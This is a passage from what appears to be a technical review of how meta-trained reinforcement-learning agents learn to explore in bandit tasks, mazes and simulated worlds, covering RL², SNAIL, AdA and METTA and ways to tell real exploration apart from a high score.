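Norman and Clune did the same with a grid in which the agent sees only its own coordinates and must step on hidden squares to learn their rewards. In one version, the rewards are drawn uniformly between −4 and 2, so the agent loses 1 point on average when it steps on a new reward square. One in three of these squares has a positive reward, averaging 1 point, which the agent can collect again in later episodes. Trying a new square therefore gains an average of a third of a point per later episode, so it is worthwhile only if more than three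 episodes remain. In the other version, the rewards are between 0 and 2, so even an agent that maximizes only immediate reward should look for them.

To count as exploring, an agent must give up immediate reward, use what it finds, and end up with more than it would have earned by never exploring. Giving up reward is not enough, because a random agent does that too. Random pulls earned about 5 in the costly bandit, far below the 50 available from the fixed arm. Norman and Clune suggest that even the agent of DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, which adapts quickly to complex new tasks, may never have had to give up immediate reward to explore.

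### Why a high score is not enough

Although Rentschler and Roberts define exploration by its aim, they measure it mainly by total average reward. They reason that an agent that does not explore will exploit whatever it first comes across and earn little. That is often true, but a greedy policy can also score well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, ran three hand-written algorithms on 64 five-armed bandits with noisy payoffs:

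| Algorithm | Average reward, first 50 pulls | Average reward, 300 pulls | Lifetimes with no pull of the best arm from pull 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.91 | 1.04 | 4.7% |

The greedy algorithm abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its lifetimes and still matched Thompson sampling on average reward. When it happens to settle on the best arm, it keeps choosing that arm instead of testing the others, and the extra reward makes up for the lifetimes in which it gets stuck on a worse one.

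Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same on a bandit where the best of five arms pays out 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. They rescaled the rewards so that always pulling the best arm scores 1 on average and always pulling a worse one scores 0. Over 200 pulls, the median score was 0.60 for the greedy algorithm and 0.59 for Thompson sampling. Yet in 47 percent of its runs, the greedy algorithm never pulled the best arm in the last 100 pulls.

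We can learn little about exploration from a trained network's score unless we also know how a greedy policy would score. Rentschler and Roberts compare their bandit agent with Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy, random choice and an oracle that knows the best arm, but not with a purely greedy policy.

### Measuring the behaviour itself

Greedy frequency is the share of pulls on which the agent takes the arm with the highest average payoff so far. It can be low because the agent is exploring or because its choices are noisy, and an agent with a high greedy frequency may still have explored briefly and effectively at the start. Greedy frequency also depends on the history the agent sees. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave an upper confidence bound algorithm 30-pull histories and recorded its next choice after each. It took the greedy arm 84 percent of the time when the histories came from random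 pulls and 55 percent when they came from Thompson sampling.

Which arm is the greedy choice can depend on how reward probabilities are estimated. An arm that gave a reward on its only pull has a higher average than one that gave a reward on eight of ten pulls. But if all reward probabilities were equally likely before any pulls, the estimates are 0.67 and 0.75, so the second arm is the greedy choice.

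A suffix failure occurs when, from some step on, the agent never chooses the best arm again. For example, if arm C is best and an agent with a lifetime of 100 pulls chooses it only on pulls 3 and 17, the second half of that lifetime is a suffix failure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report the share of lifetimes in which this happens. A suffix failure is strong evidence of a lasting problem, because an agent cannot find out it was wrong about an arm it never pulls. But the measure misses greedy agents that settle on the best arm by luck. It can also count good play as failure, since in a short lifetime the best policy may give up on the best arm after a few bad results.

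An agent that pulls arms at random almost never has a suffix failure, although it never uses what it learns. To detect such agents, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also multiply the least-used arm's share of pulls by the number of arms. If the least-used of five arms got 18 of 100 pulls, the result is 0.9. A value that stays near 1 means the agent is still spreading its pulls evenly.

Action entropy is the entropy of the shares of pulls each arm receives over an agent's lifetime. An agent that divides its pulls evenly between four arms scores 2 bits, and one that uses a single arm scores 0. The measure ignores order, so ten pulls of A followed by ten of B score 1 bit, the same as twenty pulls that alternate between them.

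Rentschler and Roberts instead use entropy to measure how much the agent's action at a given point varies between repeated runs of the same task. The entropy starts high and falls, which they interpret as exploration giving way to exploitation. But they start each run with different random experience in the agent's memory, so a greedy agent could produce the same curve. Chance differences in early rewards would lead it to choose different arms in different runs, until more evidence led it to choose the same one.

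In a maze or grid, researchers can record state visitation, which is how the agent divides its time among the possible locations. An agent that walks through 20 new squares has covered more ground than one that paces 20 times between two squares, so it matters whether the measure counts moves or distinct squares. One method that Norman and Clune tested produced agents that moved a lot but mostly returned to squares they had already visited.

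Time spent on each square can also be a misleading measure of exploration. In the example Rentschler and Roberts show, the agent spent 85 percent of its time on just two squares in the first three episodes, and 73 percent from the eighth episode on, although they describe it as visiting a broad range of squares early and concentrating on good paths later. They attribute such high figures to agents walking into walls. The drop in the share of time spent in holes, from about 9 percent to almost nothing, is the clearer sign of learning.

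Improvement from one attempt to the next shows whether the agent uses what it found. If it takes 80 steps to reach the target on its first attempt at a maze and 30 on its second, it has probably remembered something. If so, moving the target between attempts should eliminate the gain. But an agent can improve without having looked for the information, as the greedy policy did when it went from 0.55 to 0.7. An early sacrifice followed by a larger gain is better evidence that the agent sought it. Norman and Clune's own agent, which has separately trained policies for exploring and exploiting, showed this pattern in the costly bandit. It earned close to nothing per pull for about ten pulls, then switched sharply to near-optimal play and finished with about 128, compared with 50 for never exploring.

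## How close trained agents come to the best possible play on bandits

In 2016, two groups trained recurrent networks, whose internal activity serves as memory, on thousands of random bandits, with the arms' payoffs as the only reward. Duan and colleagues called the method RL², because a slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network to act as a fast one. Wang and colleagues called essentially the same method deep meta-reinforcement learning. Both groups used standard policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly. The experiments are a decade old and the networks are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the same kinds of task. They can also estimate roughly how well an ideal agent would do on a bandit.

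### How much of a good score needs exploration

Duan and colleagues used bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms and allowed 10, 100 or 500 pulls per bandit. Each arm paid 1 with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid 0. The scores below are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 bandits for each combination of arms and pulls. Duan and colleagues gave the hand-written strategies some help. For example, they supplied the Gittins index strategy with the true distribution of probabilities and used whichever approximation of the index scored best.

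| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 5 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned 78.7 and the Gittins index earned 78.3, though the index is not exactly optimal over a limited number of pulls. But the greedy policy also does well on these bandits, scoring 0.88 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the Gittins index scores 1. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the greedy policy ties with the index. A network could therefore do very well on the shorter bandits without ever giving up expected reward to learn something.

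The greedy policy does so well because it explores without being designed to. Every arm's estimate starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/3 if the first pull fails, so the policy moves on to an untried arm, whose estimate is still 0.5. It keeps switching, without giving up any expected immediate reward, until an arm succeeds. But once it has found an arm that succeeds 70 percent of the time, it will rarely leave to look for one that succeeds 95 percent of the time.

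That matters most when there are many arms and many pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the greedy policy scores 0.72 on the same scale and RL² scores 0.88. The Gittins index earns 61 more reward than the greedy policy, and RL² earns 36 more, or about 60 percent of that gain. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would earn about 490. The regret, or shortfall from that total, is about 27 for the Gittins index, 51 for RL² and 87 for the greedy policy.

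RL²'s score is good evidence that the network explores. The greedy policy in this comparison uses the correct estimate of every arm, so a network that always took the arm with the highest expected payoff would earn about 403. RL² earned 439, so it must sometimes have chosen an arm that looked worse and gained from it later, though it could have explored better.

The agent's memory might have been too weak to keep track of 50 arms, or training might have failed to find a good enough policy. To find out which, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded games played by the Gittins index strategy. On new bandits, it did as well as the Gittins index. The network was therefore capable of nearly optimal play, and the shortfall came from the outer-loop reinforcement learning. Imitation is an easier way to learn because a demonstration gives the right choice at every pull, while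 noisy payoffs don't directly show which of 500 pulls helped.

### Longer lifetimes and other networks

Changing the network can still help. Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, used much the same policy-gradient training with a network called SNAIL. A recurrent network compresses the past into a summary that it updates at every step, while SNAIL has attention layers that can look up any earlier pull directly.

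With 50 arms and 500 pulls, SNAIL earned 442.6, only slightly more than RL². The difference grew when Mishra and colleagues doubled the number of pulls to 1,000. SNAIL earned 889.8, a recurrent network 847.4, the Gittins index 944.1 and random play 499.8. On a scale where random play is 0 and the Gittins index is 1, the recurrent network's score fell from 0.88 to 0.78 with the doubling, and SNAIL's fell only from 0.90 to 0.88.

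This is consistent with the imitation test, in which the recurrent network had enough memory. That test covered 500 pulls, and it showed only that suitable weights exist, not that reward training can find them. Mishra and colleagues argue that their design is also easier to train than a recurrent network. A better network can therefore help the outer loop find good weights even when the old one could, in principle, have played just as well.

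The same experiments tested model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which stores what it learns about the current bandit in its weights. It looks for starting weights from which a single training update on a new task produces a good policy. With 100 pulls, MAML earned 67.1 on 5 arms and 70.3 on 50, less than the greedy policy earned on the same kinds of bandit. With 10 pulls, it did about as well as the greedy policy. MAML differs from RL² in other ways too, but the result fits the argument that facts about the current task are better stored in memory than in the weights.

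Wang and colleagues started with an easier case, with two independent arms and 100 pulls. Their network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound method, but higher regret than the Gittins index. When they removed the last reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance, as we would expect of an agent that can't see the results of its choices.

The published curves average the best 5 of 100 training runs, each with a randomly chosen learning rate and discount factor. Wang and colleagues picked those five by their performance on one set of 150 test bandits and plotted their results on another 150, so lucky results in the first set do not inflate the curves. But the curves show how well the method can do with well-chosen settings, and a typical run may do much worse.

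### Paying for information

On ordinary bandits, we have to infer exploration from a difference in total reward. Wang and colleagues also built a bandit where we can see it directly. It has 11 arms, and the payoffs involve no chance. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payoff of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. Each lifetime lasts five pulls, and the target changes from one lifetime to the next.

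Before the first pull, the agent has no idea which arm is the target. Any of the first ten arms pays (9 × 1 + 5)/10 = 1.4 on average. The informative arm pays only 0.55 on average and never more than 1, so it is always the worst choice for immediate reward, or tied for worst. An agent that pulls it first and then goes to the target earns

0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55

on average. A greedy agent tries the ordinary arms one by one and stays with the target if it finds it. It has a one in ten chance of finding the target on each of the five pulls and misses it in half of all lifetimes, so it earns 11 on average. Thompson sampling searches in the same way even when it has the correct prior.

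The trained network pulled the informative arm first, giving up 0.85 on that pull, and then took the target on every remaining pull. It learned to do this from its total reward alone. This result meets even the strictest definition of exploration.

Two features of the experiment made the task easier. The informative arm was the eleventh in every lifetime, so the weights could store the rule "pull arm 11 first", and the network did not have to find that arm in each lifetime. Wang and colleagues also gave the network each possible reward as a separate input instead of the usual single number, so the inputs for payoffs of 0.3 and 0.4 differed as much as those for 0.3 and 5.

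Without this second aid, the method can fail. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested RL² on nearly the same bandit, with six pulls, and gave the network its last reward as an ordinary number. The network still learned to pull the informative arm first, but it did not consistently use what that arm revealed. It had to turn small differences in the reward value into ten different choices. The two experiments also differ in network size and discount factor, so the reward format may not fully explain the failure.

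Kuo and colleagues fixed the problem by training the recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward. A separate policy network uses the recurrent network's summary to choose actions, and learns from reward. This agent learned the optimal policy on the same bandit. It gets no bonus for exploring and uses its predictions only to build a better memory, not to plan. But because it learns from more than reward, it is weaker evidence that reward alone is enough.

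Another test was Tiger, a classic problem in which opening one door gives a reward of 10 and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives a penalty of 100. The agent can first listen, for a penalty of 1, and get a report that is right 70 or 80 percent of the time, depending on the version. RL² came close to the optimum in most versions but fell short in the hardest, where reports were 70 percent accurate and the tiger had a 10 percent chance of changing doors at each step.

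Tiger is a less demanding test of exploration than it appears. Opening a door at even odds gives an average reward of −45, so listening gives the best immediate reward. If reports are 80 percent accurate and the tiger stays put, the expected reward for opening the safer door becomes positive after two reports that agree. A greedy agent would therefore also listen before opening a door, although it might stop too soon.

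### Arms that change

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on two-armed "restless" bandits, whose reward probabilities change during a lifetime. The probabilities changed quickly in some lifetimes and slowly in others, and the agent could tell which only from its own rewards. The agent should give more weight to recent results when the probabilities change quickly, because old results soon become useless.

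The network had lower regret than an upper confidence bound method, Thompson sampling, and a simple learning rule that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. When Wang and colleagues fitted that simple rule to the network's choices, the best-fitting fraction was higher in the fast-changing lifetimes. The network had therefore learned during training to adjust its own speed of learning, and it could do so afterwards with its weights frozen.

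This is impressive adaptation, but it is little evidence that the agent learned to explore. The two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gave the same information about both. The agent could always pull the arm that looked better without losing any information.

In Kuo and colleagues' changing bandits, the arms changed independently, so the agent learned about an arm only by pulling it. In one version, each arm gave a reward either 90 or 10 percent of the time and had a 10 percent chance of switching between these rates at every step. RL² came close to the optimal return over 300 pulls. But even here, a greedy policy can't stay stuck on the worse arm for long. While the agent isn't pulling an arm, the chance that it is in its good state returns towards one half. After the current arm turns bad and a few pulls fail, the other arm looks better.

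### Does the network keep track of the odds?

A network can earn nearly the optimal reward without working like an optimal agent, so Mikulik and colleagues tested both how trained networks behave and what happens inside them. They trained ten networks on each of four kinds of two-armed bandit and compared the networks with an agent that used Gittins indices. Each bandit allowed 20 pulls. Two kinds had payoffs of 0 or 1, and the other two had normally distributed payoffs.

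To compare behaviour, they took the difference in reward:

d = | (1/K) Σ Σ (r_optimal − r_network) |

The inner sum runs over the 20 pulls and the outer sum over K = 500 test lifetimes. Comparing the choices directly would be unfair because more than one choice is often optimal. For example, before the first pull of two identical-looking arms, either is fine. The finding that trained networks are almost indistinguishable from the optimal agent is based on this measure. The ten training runs differed early on but ended with nearly the same results.

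The main weakness of this result is that the bandits are easy. With two arms and 20 pulls, a policy that explores too little loses little reward. Mikulik and colleagues compared their networks with untrained ones and with networks that could see only the last few pulls, but not with a greedy policy. Since a greedy policy tied with the Gittins index on the shortest bandits that Duan and colleagues tested, a small difference in reward is weaker evidence here than it would be with 50 arms and 500 pulls.

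The internal comparison is a stricter test. On bandits that pay 0 or 1, the optimal agent's memory is four counts of successes and failures, while the network's is 512 numbers. Mikulik and colleagues fed both agents the same history of pulls and rewards, and trained a small additional network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. They then measured how accurate the translation was and how much reward changed when an agent chose its action from a translated memory. If translation works in both directions, the two agents carry out equivalent computations.

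Translation worked well in only one direction. Translating the network's memory into the optimal agent's counts was accurate, and acting on the translated counts changed the reward very little. Translating the counts into the network's memory sometimes led to noticeably worse choices, probably because the network stores more information than it needs. A success followed by a failure on the same arm gives the same counts as a failure followed by a success, but the network may end up in a different internal state in each case. If so, its state can't be recovered from the counts alone.

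Translating the memory accurately proves little on its own, because even untrained networks did fairly well on that part of the test. A large random network tends to give every history its own internal state, from which the counts can be recovered. Training changes how the network acts on that memory. Kuo and colleagues repeated the test on two-armed bandits with 40 pulls and found the same one-way match in the recurrent layer. With prediction training, their network came much closer to a match in both directions.

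Other recent work gives more reason to doubt that these networks' internal states represent proper beliefs. de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls and estimated how much uncertainty their internal states expressed. As a Bayesian agent sees more pulls, it should become more certain, and each new result should change its belief less. The networks' estimated uncertainty fell as expected, but their internal states changed more with each step instead of less.

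The estimate depends on assumptions about how a network not designed to hold probabilities would represent them, and only one of the versions de Vries and colleagues tried gave informative results. These ordinary networks also earned more reward in training than the explicitly Bayesian alternatives, so an agent can evidently play a bandit well without representing the probabilities neatly.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between reward and reasoning in transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers learned from examples labelled with the right answer rather than from reward, and most learned to predict the best arm from a history of pulls. In theory, with unlimited data and a large enough network, this training should produce Thompson sampling.

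They tested two properties that any such agent must have. First, shuffling the order of past pulls should not affect its next choice, since the order carries no information about fixed arms. Second, its choice probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. If its probability of choosing arm A would rise, on average, over the next few pulls, that probability should already be higher now. The transformers failed both tests on several kinds of bandit, even when their regret was close to that of Thompson sampling. Near-optimal reward on a bandit is therefore poor evidence that an agent is doing a Bayesian calculation. This does not contradict the results of Mikulik and colleagues, who trained a different kind of network with reward.

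For the present question, it matters less whether the network keeps exact odds than whether it treats a little-known arm differently from a well-known one. Binz and Schulz tested this on two-armed bandits with ten pulls by fitting a formula to the choices of networks trained with a version of RL²:

probability of choosing A = Φ(w₁V + w₂U + w₃V/S)

V is how much better A looks than B, U is how much more uncertain A is than B, and S is the combined uncertainty about both. Φ turns the result into a probability. A large w₁ means the network mostly prefers the better-looking arm, with some noise. A large w₂ means it favours the less-known arm because it is less known, as upper confidence bound methods do. A large w₃ means it behaves like Thompson sampling, with choices that become more random as uncertainty grows.

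Binz and Schulz limited how much information the network's weights could hold. Networks with very tight limits made noisy choices based mainly on which arm looked better. As the limit rose, their behaviour became more like Thompson sampling, and the least restricted networks also somewhat favoured the less-known arm. In the Horizon Task, which compares games with one free choice left and games with several, networks with looser limits were also more inclined to pick the less-known arm when more choices remained. This suggests that they were exploring because the information would be useful, which cannot be determined from a score alone. The results also mean that a network can learn a cruder form of exploration because its weights cannot hold enough information for a better one.

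### Outside the training distribution

A network that plays well on the task distribution it was trained on may do badly on others. Wang and colleagues tested this with two-armed bandits whose arms were linked, so that if one arm gave a reward with probability p, the other did so with probability 1 − p. The probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy version, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium one, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard one. In a fourth version, p could be anything from 0 to 1. They trained networks on each of these and on independent arms, then tested every network on every version.

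Networks trained on linked arms did better on linked arms than those trained on independent arms, and worse on independent arms. When arms are linked, pulling either one reveals everything about both, and an arm that pays more than half the time is always the better one. Exploring the other arm was therefore never useful in training, and the network didn't learn to do it. Suppose this network is given independent arms that pay 60 and 90 percent of the time, and it happens to start with the first. It would stay with that arm and lose an average of 0.3 per pull.

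The networks transferred better within the linked family. Those trained on the easy or medium version also did well when p could be anything. Networks trained on the medium version did as well on the hard version as those trained on it, or slightly better. Networks trained on the hard version transferred poorly to the others. Choosing the right arm in the hard version gains only 0.2 per pull, so the rewards may have been too noisy to learn from.

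Networks can also perform well over lifetimes somewhat longer than those they trained on. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on 20 pulls, and in the examples they show, regret stayed close to the optimal agent's when play continued to 30. The language models in Chen and colleagues' *When Greedy Wins* trained on 50 pulls and remained competitive with standard bandit algorithms over 300, including on a type of payoff they had not trained on.

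It is harder for an agent to adapt when the change affects how much information it should gather. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the version of Tiger in which the tiger moves, using reports that were 70 percent accurate, then tested them without further training on reports that were 80 percent accurate. The agent should now listen less before it opens a door, because each report is more informative. The agent with prediction training came close to the optimum, with an average return of −15.9, while RL² averaged −25.6. But RL² had not reached the optimum at 70 percent accuracy either, so some of its loss may come from poor play it learned before the task changed.

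## Exploration learned in mazes and simulated worlds

In a bandit problem, an agent can learn about any arm by pulling it once. In a maze, it may have to walk a long way before it sees anything new, so exploring takes a sequence of actions, and choosing those actions at random is inefficient. An agent that starts at one end of a ten-step corridor and moves forwards or backwards at random takes about 100 steps on average to reach the other end. Early in training, the outer loop depends on this randomness, so it may rarely produce a good search to reinforce.

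The agent also has more to remember. On a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, it only needs to count each arm's successes and failures. In a maze, it has to keep track of where it is, which corridors it has tried and, once it has found the target, how to get back there. It may have to work all this out from camera images in which different corridors look alike.

### Random problems with ten situations

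Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on simpler tasks without images, in which the agent moved between ten situations using five actions. The average reward for each action in each situation was random, as were the probabilities of where it led. Each episode lasted ten steps and began in the same situation, so the agent had to reach another situation to learn about the actions there.

The table shows average total reward. The greedy method plans as if its best estimate of the task were correct. The "best exploring method" is whichever of five hand-designed methods with built-in exploration scored highest.

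| Episodes | Random | Greedy | Best exploring method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 134.8 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 368.8 | 427.8 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 769.3 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1172.9 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1578.5 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

RL² has its clearest lead in short lifetimes, but this lead is weak evidence about exploration. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well there because it started exploiting sooner. A lifetime of ten episodes gives the agent only 100 steps, far too few to learn where all 50 combinations of situation and action lead. RL² could also respond to each reward immediately, while several of the hand-designed methods changed their plans only between episodes.

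The scores at 100 episodes are better evidence that RL² explores. The greedy method waits until the end of each ten-step episode to change plans, but it loses little reward this way over a lifetime of 1,000 steps. Yet RL² earned 335 more reward than the greedy method, about 85 percent of the best exploring method's lead. RL² had no bonus for exploring, so it learned this from the task's reward alone.

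Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² falls behind in long lifetimes because the outer loop's problem gets harder. The discount factor of 0.99 may also have contributed, because it gave a reward 500 steps away less than 1 percent of its full weight during training, while the scores in the table count every step equally.

### Finding a target and going back to it

In the visual mazes, Duan and colleagues trained RL² on 1,000 combinations of layout and target position and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The training mazes were five squares by five, and each training lifetime had two episodes. The tests also included longer lifetimes and mazes of nine squares by nine.

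| Episode | Small mazes: steps to target | Small mazes: success | Large mazes: steps to target | Large mazes: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% |

The average successful path in the small mazes was about a quarter shorter in the second episode than in the first, so the agent was using what it had found. But it did not keep improving after that, although it could have looked for shorter routes or at least repeated its best one. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again in the second episode. In the large mazes, the second path was longer than the first in more than a quarter of cases.

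These figures come from the best training run. Results varied widely among runs that used the same method with different random starting weights, so a successful run shows that training with reward can produce a network that searches and remembers, but not that it does so reliably.

Searching also increased an agent's reward within a single episode. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, an agent that never finds the target scores −10 over 250 steps. An agent that finds it in 52 steps scores about −1.1, from about 2.1 in penalties and a reward of 1.

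Wang and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Mirowski and colleagues. The maze's layout never changed, but the goal moved to a new place in each lifetime. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A control network without memory, which saw only the current image, did not get faster, so the improvement depended on remembering the goal's location. This agent had less to explore than RL² did, because its weights could store the layout.

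A network can also learn to consider where its actions lead, even though its training is model-free. Wang and colleagues tested this with a task where the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to room A 75 percent of the time and to room B otherwise, and the other has the opposite odds. In each lifetime, one room gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent.

Suppose the agent takes the first action, happens to reach room B and gets a reward. If it repeated whatever had just earned a reward, it would take the first action again. The second action is better because it leads to room B more often, and the trained network's choices followed this pattern. That doesn't prove that it plans ahead, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it instead learned a useful summary of its situation. The odds of reaching each room were also the same in every lifetime, so the network could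 have stored them in its weights.

### Learning from one choice

Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow ran on monkeys in 1949. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The same object hid the food on every attempt, but the objects' positions changed. After a fixed number of attempts, Harlow replaced both objects. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one choice to learn which of two new objects to pick.

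In the version for networks, the agent looks at a simulated screen and chooses one of two photographs by turning its view towards it. One photograph gives a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1. A lifetime has up to ten choices between the same two photographs, which swap sides at random. Before each choice, the agent must look at a cross in the centre of the screen, so it has to remember the previous result for many steps.

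After training, a successful network chose the correct photograph every time from the second choice onwards, whether its first choice had been right or wrong. It did this even with photographs it had never seen. Every training run had the same tasks and reward, but most did not reach this level. With the best settings, 43 percent of runs reached it when the network had two recurrent layers, compared with 26 percent when it had one.

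The networks learned this from reward, but the task barely tests exploration. The two photographs are equally promising at first, and choosing either one reveals which is correct, so a greedy agent with a good memory would play the same way. The hard part is recognising the photographs and remembering what happened.

### AdA's experiments with hidden rules

DeepMind tested the same approach on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, with an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA sees a three-dimensional world through a first-person camera and receives a description of its goal, such as holding a black cube. The object it needs often does not exist yet, so AdA has to make it by combining other objects, and it may not know the rules for doing so.

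In one test task, one pair of objects reacts to produce the black cube, and another pair reacts to destroy objects that AdA needs, which can make the goal impossible for the rest of the episode. The next episode restores the objects, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can avoid repeating the mistake. In its first one or two episodes, AdA tried different combinations until it found the solution or reached a dead end. After finding the solution, it collected the right objects more efficiently. By the eighth episode, it scored nearly as well as a version that had trained further on the test tasks.

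AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Each training lifetime had one to six episodes, which lasted between 10 and 40 seconds each. In tests on 1,000 new tasks, its score improved on more than 80 percent of them when it had more episodes. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as 100 human players did. AdA failed some tasks that the human players could do, including one that requires pushing two objects together with a third.

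AdA gets no bonus for exploring. It earns reward only while it meets its goal, but reward was not the only thing that made training work:

- **Memory.** AdA uses a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 past steps, the length of six of the longest episodes. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size did much worse. Adding attention, which let it look up its own past activity, recovered most of the difference.
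- **Curriculum.** Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. The developers therefore favoured tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own future reward were poor in the last episode of a lifetime. They ignored errors in earlier episodes because those might only reflect exploration. AdA did much better with this selection than with randomly chosen tasks.
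- **A teacher.** For its first four billion training steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent, which had itself learned from reward. Without this help, a large network performed worse than one less than a tenth its size.

AdA's training algorithm also learns to predict rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead, and its developers call it model-based. AdA is therefore not a pure example of model-free training, although it has no hand-built model of the world. Its results are still evidence that an agent can learn to experiment without being rewarded for it, provided it has a good memory and carefully chosen tasks.

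### Whether AdA gives anything up to explore

Norman and Clune doubt that AdA ever had to give up reward to explore, because they interpret its results as showing it always maximised the return of its current episode. If they are right, each of AdA's experiments was an attempt to succeed immediately, and it remembered the ones that failed.

The evidence comes from a test by AdA's developers. AdA is told how many episodes remain, so it could experiment more in the first of eight episodes than in a single episode. If doing so reduced its immediate reward, its first-episode score should be lower with eight episodes than with one. The scores were almost identical. AdA also scored as well in a single episode as an agent trained only on single-episode lifetimes.

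This fits Norman and Clune's interpretation but does not prove it, because a sacrifice might not have been worthwhile in these tasks. In one of them, the goal object is behind one of two doors, and the player has time to reach only one door per episode. Trying either door first gives AdA the same chance of success and the same information. Even an agent that maximized its total reward across all episodes would therefore gain nothing by behaving differently when more episodes remain.

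Settling the question would require testing AdA on a task in which immediate reward competes with information. Suppose AdA has already found a slow way to meet its goal, which leaves it 5 seconds to collect reward in each episode. It could spend the whole first episode testing combinations that might reveal a faster way, which would leave 20 seconds in every later episode. If the test fails, it can go back to the slow way. With eight episodes, the test is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about one in twenty, but with only one episode it is never worthwhile. An agent that changed its behaviour accordingly would clearly be giving up immediate reward to explore.

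AdA's developers acknowledge that they may have discouraged this kind of exploration. They trained it on the rewards from every episode and used a discount factor below 1, which favours early reward. RL² earned no reward in a maze task that Norman and Clune designed to penalise exploration.

AdA can still give up immediate reward within an episode. It crosses the world and tries combinations for many steps before it earns anything, so it is not greedy in the bandit sense. It is unclear whether it will accept a worse episode now to get a better one later.

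The number of episodes per lifetime in training affected how AdA used later episodes. Agents trained on lifetimes of up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. When the developers raised the maximum to 24, agents did better in later episodes, even without a longer memory. With a longer memory, they kept improving for more than half an hour. The developers think longer lifetimes taught the agents better ways to explore and refine their solutions. This could be true even if the agents never gave up reward in the first episode.

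### Newer agents with longer memories

Other researchers have since applied this kind of training to robots and language models. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single policy, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulation, that controls many kinds of legged and wheeled robots and uses a long memory to adapt to each one. But a robot learns about its body whenever it tries to move, so it may not need to explore separately. Language models can also improve over repeated attempts. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) reports this in a gridworld not seen in training, and *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports it in games with unknown maps.

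Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested search more directly in *METTA*. They placed an agent in a seven-by-seven maze, with the goal at least ten squares away by the shortest route. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Each lifetime had ten episodes of up to 500 steps. They trained the agent on 100 tasks, then tested it on 24 new ones.

The agent, also called METTA, has two kinds of memory. The first is a small network that updates its own weights at every step of an episode by learning to predict one transformed version of its latest input from another. It resets before the next episode. The second stores a summary of each past episode and retrieves the relevant ones. The agent's other weights stay frozen during a test.

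Najar and colleagues compared METTA with ECET and TrMRL, two agents that use transformers as memory. The table shows results after 1.5 million steps of training. Overlap is the number of squares the agent visited in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number it visited in either.

| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
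| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |

An overlap of 1 means TrMRL visited the same squares in one episode as in the next. High overlap can be fine, because an agent that knows where the goal is should take the same short route each time. But TrMRL and ECET also used most of their 500 steps, so they were mostly repeating long or unsuccessful searches. METTA saw more of the maze in about half as many steps. Its first episode also covered more ground as training went on, and its later episodes headed more directly for the goal.

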